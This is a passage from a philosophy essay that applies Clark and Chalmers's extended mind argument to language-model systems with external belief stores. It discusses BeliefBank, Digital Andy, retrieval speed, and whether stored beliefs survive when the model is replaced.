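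Clark and Chalmers find it needlessly complicated to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address by reading it. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so an opponent who says this would have to add the same extra step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs even though nothing inside their heads differs.

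Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga remembers. Similarly, a stored belief reaches a model through the prompt, along with the user's question. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto and his notebook nonetheless form a single system, so information passing between them is more like information moving within a brain than like perception.

### Four conditions

Not every handy record contains beliefs. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

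1. He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and that is why it is in the notebook.

They consider the first three features crucial and the fourth debatable. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves belief, and there is no exact cutoff.

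BeliefBank with feedback does well on the first condition, because its software searches the store before the model answers each question. An agent that decides when to search does worse if it often answers from its weights alone. Clark and Chalmers make the same point about someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking their personal organiser.

A store meets the second condition better for some entries than for others. The search might find "a poodle is a dog" for one question and miss it for another worded differently. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is only weakly linked to the rest of her brain. They still credit her with beliefs if she can retrieve the information, but would hesitate if she had to struggle and got mixed results. By this standard, an unreliable search is a bigger problem than a slow one.

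The third condition conflicts with good updating. Current models often accept a false sentence in the prompt, so a careful system should check an entry before relying on it. But if Otto rang the museum every time he read its address, we would say he had a note of the address and was checking whether it was correct. A system therefore seems to believe its entries less the more carefully it checks them.

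Inga's example suggests a way to avoid this. She trusts her memory without checking it, but changes her mind if she reaches 53rd Street and finds no museum. Automatic endorsement concerns the moment of recall, so it allows later revision. A system could therefore check a sentence before storing it, check it again when contrary evidence arrives, and otherwise act on it without checking. An extra check before an irreversible action wouldn't be evidence against belief either, since people double-check what they believe when a mistake would be serious. A system that checked every entry at every reading would fail the condition, and we could reasonably call its entries hypotheses.

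The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. BeliefBank's entries start as the model's own answers, which is a kind of endorsement, though nothing shows that it is conscious. But the solver then changes some of them. For example, the model answered that a pine is a vertebrate, and the solver reversed that answer, leaving an entry the model had never endorsed. That entry can meet the condition only if the solver's choice counts as the system's endorsement.

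### Digital Andy

Clark has since helped apply these ideas to a language model. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a version of GPT-3.5 with an external memory of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When a user asks a question, an application searches the memory for the passages most similar to it, either 20 paragraphs or 5 longer sections. The application then puts these passages in the prompt and tells the model to answer as Andy Clark.

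The model was tested on 20 questions. Without the memory, it didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware", and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With the memory, it got both right. But it also did so without the memory when simply told to impersonate Clark, so it must already have learned a good deal about his work in training.

Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, because Otto presumably doesn't have the museum's address in his head as well as in his notebook. They conclude that it isn't fatal. If Inga relied on a notebook as Otto does, it would guide her actions in the same way, even though she could have remembered the address. The important question is whether the model uses the retrieved text, and they think it does, partly because some answers were better with the memory. For example, the model connected a puzzle called the Dark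 Room Problem with predictive processing, a theory of the brain prominent in Clark's work, only when it had the memory.

A second difficulty, the agency problem, leads the three authors to deny that Digital Andy is an extended system. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the application receives the question, searches the memory, writes the prompt, calls the model and displays the answer. The model only receives text. We could equally well describe the model as part of the application's extended processing. The authors don't all agree on how much the agency problem matters, and the published verdict is the lead author Smart's. They also leave open whether a language model has beliefs at all, since their question about extension could also apply to a system that only computes.

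The verdict could change if the model started the search itself. In active retrieval, the system uses the probabilities of the words in the model's first attempt to judge whether the model can answer well from its weights, and searches the memory only if it can't. This would also reduce redundancy. Smart and colleagues think agents that decide when to use a search engine or another tool also avoid the agency problem.

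Letting the system write and revise its own store doesn't by itself answer the objection, which is about who starts the search. In BeliefBank, ordinary software starts every step, so the model is as passive as in Digital Andy. An agent that chooses to save a sentence and later chooses to look it up is much more like Otto. But it can also choose not to look, and then it may fail the first condition. It would resemble Otto in both respects only if it reliably chose to search whenever the store was relevant.

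This difficulty arises only if we take the model to be the believer. If the believer is the whole system, it includes the search software and so starts its own searches. But then we need a reason to treat the whole system as one believer rather than as a model with useful equipment.

### A part of the mind or a tool

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, thinks external resources are usually better described as equipment than as parts of the mind. He contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on things outside the body that are not parts of the mind. Dependence alone doesn't make something a part, just as the German economy of the 1920s was not part of Germany's invasion of Poland, even though understanding the invasion requires knowing about that economy. Similarly, the solver's large effect on BeliefBank's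 accuracy shows that the results depend on the solver, but doesn't show that it belongs to a mind. If both views explain the facts equally well, Rupert prefers the embedded one because it requires less change to our existing ideas.

He also raises a dilemma about the fourth condition, past conscious endorsement. Otto can always ring directory enquiries, gets numbers easily and accepts what the operator tells him. By the first three conditions alone, he would absurdly believe the phone number of everyone in the directory. The fourth condition avoids this result, but conscious endorsement happens inside Otto's head. The head would then have a special status after all, and it would be more natural to say that he uses the notebook as a tool.

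A system that always consults Wikipedia and trusts it raises the same problem. By the first three conditions, it would believe every article, including those that contradict one another. Rupert considers the philosopher William Lycan's suggestion that the person must have caused the record to exist, but replies that someone could create a huge database with one keystroke without knowing what was in it. An agent could do much the same by saving an entire website.

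For a belief store, we could instead require that the system has judged each sentence individually, for instance by asking the model about it and weighing the answer against other entries. This requirement would exclude Wikipedia and the website but include "a poodle is a dog". The model alone wouldn't determine what the system accepts, because the rules and the solver also affect the result.

Rupert would probably answer that the judge must understand the sentences. He thinks that even an unconscious grasp of their meaning, if it is internal, would restore the special status of what is inside. The solver compares penalties without interpreting the sentences, so on this view the model would be the thinker and the solver its tool. This is a good argument against treating the solver as a thinker, but a weaker one against treating the whole system as the believer, because the model's understanding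 alone doesn't determine which sentences the system accepts and acts on.

### Whether a fast store counts as memory

Rupert also argues that external records and internal memory are too different to count as one kind of thing. Someone who tried to follow a conversation by writing everything down and leafing through the pages could not converse normally. A computer can search its records much faster, and *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) turns the parity principle into an engineering criterion based on speed.

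They interpret the first two conditions as a limit on delay. A store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if the agent can read it quickly compared with the time it takes to reason through one step. It actually becomes part of working memory if the program around the model consults it as the agent reasons. Suppose memory may take up a share β of the total time, each reasoning step takes *r* seconds and each look-up takes *c* seconds. The agent can then afford this many look-ups per step:

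look-ups per step = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*

If β is 0.1 and a step takes one second, the agent can make 953 look-ups per step when the store runs in the same program and each look-up takes about 117 microseconds. When the store is reached over a network and each look-up takes 312 milliseconds, the limit is 0.36, so the agent can't make even one look-up per step.

To test whether speed affects results, Khan and Lipizzi had two small GPT-5 models sort 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates. The models could see only their most recent exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident. These checks could take up to 100 milliseconds in total for every six alerts. With the fast store, the models investigated no incident twice. When each look-up took an extra 110 milliseconds, the store would have returned the same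 correct answers, but no check could finish within the limit, and the models made an average of 7.2 of the 12 possible repeat investigations.

The result depends on that time limit. When the program instead copied the store's contents into the context once before each group of six alerts, the models repeated only about 0.5 investigations on average. Speed therefore matters most when the facts change between steps. Khan also developed the fast store used in the tests.

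Another of their experiments shows that speed isn't enough. Agents saved up to 17 items about a planned trip in a fast store, but they searched it only once and got back at most eight items. The facts they missed as a result were all in the store. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that automatic endorsement depends on how the program is built, and they don't claim that this store was part of the agent's working memory. The security program did better because it checked the store before every investigation. Software started those searches too, so by Smart and colleagues' argument the model itself was still passive.

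Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed can prove that a store is part of a mind. Their claim is addressed to people who already define working memory by what it does. They also classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory, because reading it is slow. A belief store mostly holds long-term information too, so its entries could be beliefs even if the store failed their speed test.

### Whether only current thoughts count

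In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have the same status, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind. In her view, only occurrent states, such as what someone is thinking or feeling now, are mental in the full sense. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he has read the notebook and now thinks the museum is there. If that thought stays the same, changing the notebook won't change where he walks.

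Her point holds exactly for a frozen model, because changing the store can't affect the answer once the context is complete. Clark and Chalmers have in mind a change made before the search, which can affect the answer, so their experiment and hers don't conflict. However, if hundreds of separate instances send Ana's post to Lyon over several months, the entry explains the whole pattern, while each context explains only one parcel.

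Clark and Chalmers object that a view like Gertler's would also deny Inga her belief until she recalls the address. Gertler accepts this, and calls stored beliefs mental only in a derivative sense, because they can become or shape current thoughts. For a language-model system, this would mean that only a running instance could believe anything in the strict sense.

Gertler's other objections concern where the mind would end if Clark and Chalmers were right. She imagines Elsa, who once gave a demon permission to choose her beliefs and now has whatever thoughts it causes. The demon meets all four conditions, so it would be part of Elsa's mind, although it seems a perfect example of an outside force. Anyone who can write to a belief store has a similar power. But an entry in a store is separate from its author, so a system that acts on a planted sentence may believe something false, as deceived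 people do, without the attacker becoming part of the system. This reply helps less with Elsa, because the demon is both the author and the record.

She also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin, Ingo. The brothers would literally have some of the same beliefs, and Otto would have no special access to his own. Gertler finds this troubling because people seem to know their own minds in a way that nobody else can. Several agents can share a belief store, and developers can read it as easily as the agents can. The entries can still guide what the agents do, but this shared access may be a reason to doubt that the agents have selves in the sense that interests Gertler.

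### One model with two stores

Suppose the same frozen model serves two companies. One company's store contains "Ana works in Lyon" and the other's contains "Ana works in Porto", and Ana has only one job. Each system answers with the city in its store and addresses Ana's parcels there. It makes more sense to attribute these beliefs to the two systems, which disagree as Otto and Twin Otto do. If the beliefs belonged to the model, it would believe both sentences at once, although storing them changed none of its weights. The table applies the main accounts of belief to this case and to a second one in which developers replace the model and keep the store.

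| Account | One model, two stores | New model, old store |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-answer test | Each instance believes the entry it receives | The belief continues if the new model answers "yes" when given the entry |
| Pattern of dispositions | Each system has its own belief; the model only tends to follow what it receives | The belief continues to the extent that the old pattern of answers and actions does |
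| Best explanation of behaviour | Two believers, because this predicts the answers better than one believer who contradicts itself | The same beliefs, if they still predict what the system does |
| Representation with a causal role | Each system believes its entry if the entry affects what it does | The sentence remains, but its effect may not |
| Truth as the standard | Each system has a belief only if its entries or its model's states aim at truth | Depends on the purpose of the store and on the new model's training |
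| Evidence from the world | Each system is a candidate if it can correct its entry | The system remains a candidate if it can still do this |
| Current thoughts only | Each instance, while it is using the entry | Nothing believes the entry between runs, before or after the change |

None of these accounts gives the model itself a belief about where Ana works. The model could, however, have its own belief about a fact it learned in training, such as the capital of Poland, and one of the stores might contradict that belief.

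If the companies merged and connected both stores to one system, the same two entries would become a contradiction within a single believer, and the system would need to repair it. Whether the entries amount to a disagreement or an inconsistency therefore depends on whether they belong to two believers or one.

A temporary mix-up is harder to classify. Gertler imagines someone replacing Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. She argues that by Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the copy would be there too briefly to contain his beliefs, so if he consulted it he would be wrong about what he believes. Suppose the first company's system used the second company's store for an hour. Its instances would answer "Porto", and by the yes-answer test they would believe it. But the system would not have come to rely on that entry or have endorsed it in the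 past, so Clark and Chalmers's conditions would not clearly make "Porto" the system's belief.

### A new model with the old store

Replacing the model and keeping the store is technically easy. Smart and colleagues report that Digital Andy works just as well with newer GPT models, without changes to the stored text. If the stored beliefs belonged to the old model, they ceased to exist when it was replaced, and the new model has only a record of them.

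When developers replace a model, the search software, rules, solver, tools and tasks may all stay the same, and the system may be able to carry on with a half-finished job. This continuity gives us a reason to say that one system has changed a part, though a large one. Human inheritance seems to suggest otherwise, because if Otto died and his sister took his notebook, she wouldn't immediately believe everything in it. But in that case, most of what made Otto who he was would have gone.

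If a system's language model is replaced, whether its beliefs survive depends on how the new model treats the stored entries. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted contrary claims far more readily than Claude Opus 5. Replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 could therefore make many stored corrections ineffective, even if the store stayed the same. A dispositionalist would then say that the system had stopped believing those corrections. A representationalist would say that the sentences were still stored but no longer played the causal role that had made them beliefs.

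The new model also hasn't endorsed any of the entries. Developers could ask it to judge each one without showing it the old verdict. Agreement would show which beliefs the new model shares, though it wouldn't be independent evidence for them if both models had learned from similar text. Where the new model doesn't agree, the system could check the original sources before deciding whether to keep the entry. It shouldn't drop an entry about Ana just because the new model has no information about her.

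The store can't preserve beliefs it never contained. If the old model's answer was that copper isn't magnetic and the new one gets this wrong, the system's answer will change even though it has received no evidence about copper. A person whose opinions changed this way overnight would seem to have lost some beliefs and acquired others without a reason. The system can therefore keep its stored belief about Ana's job but lose a belief about copper that it held only through the old model's weights.
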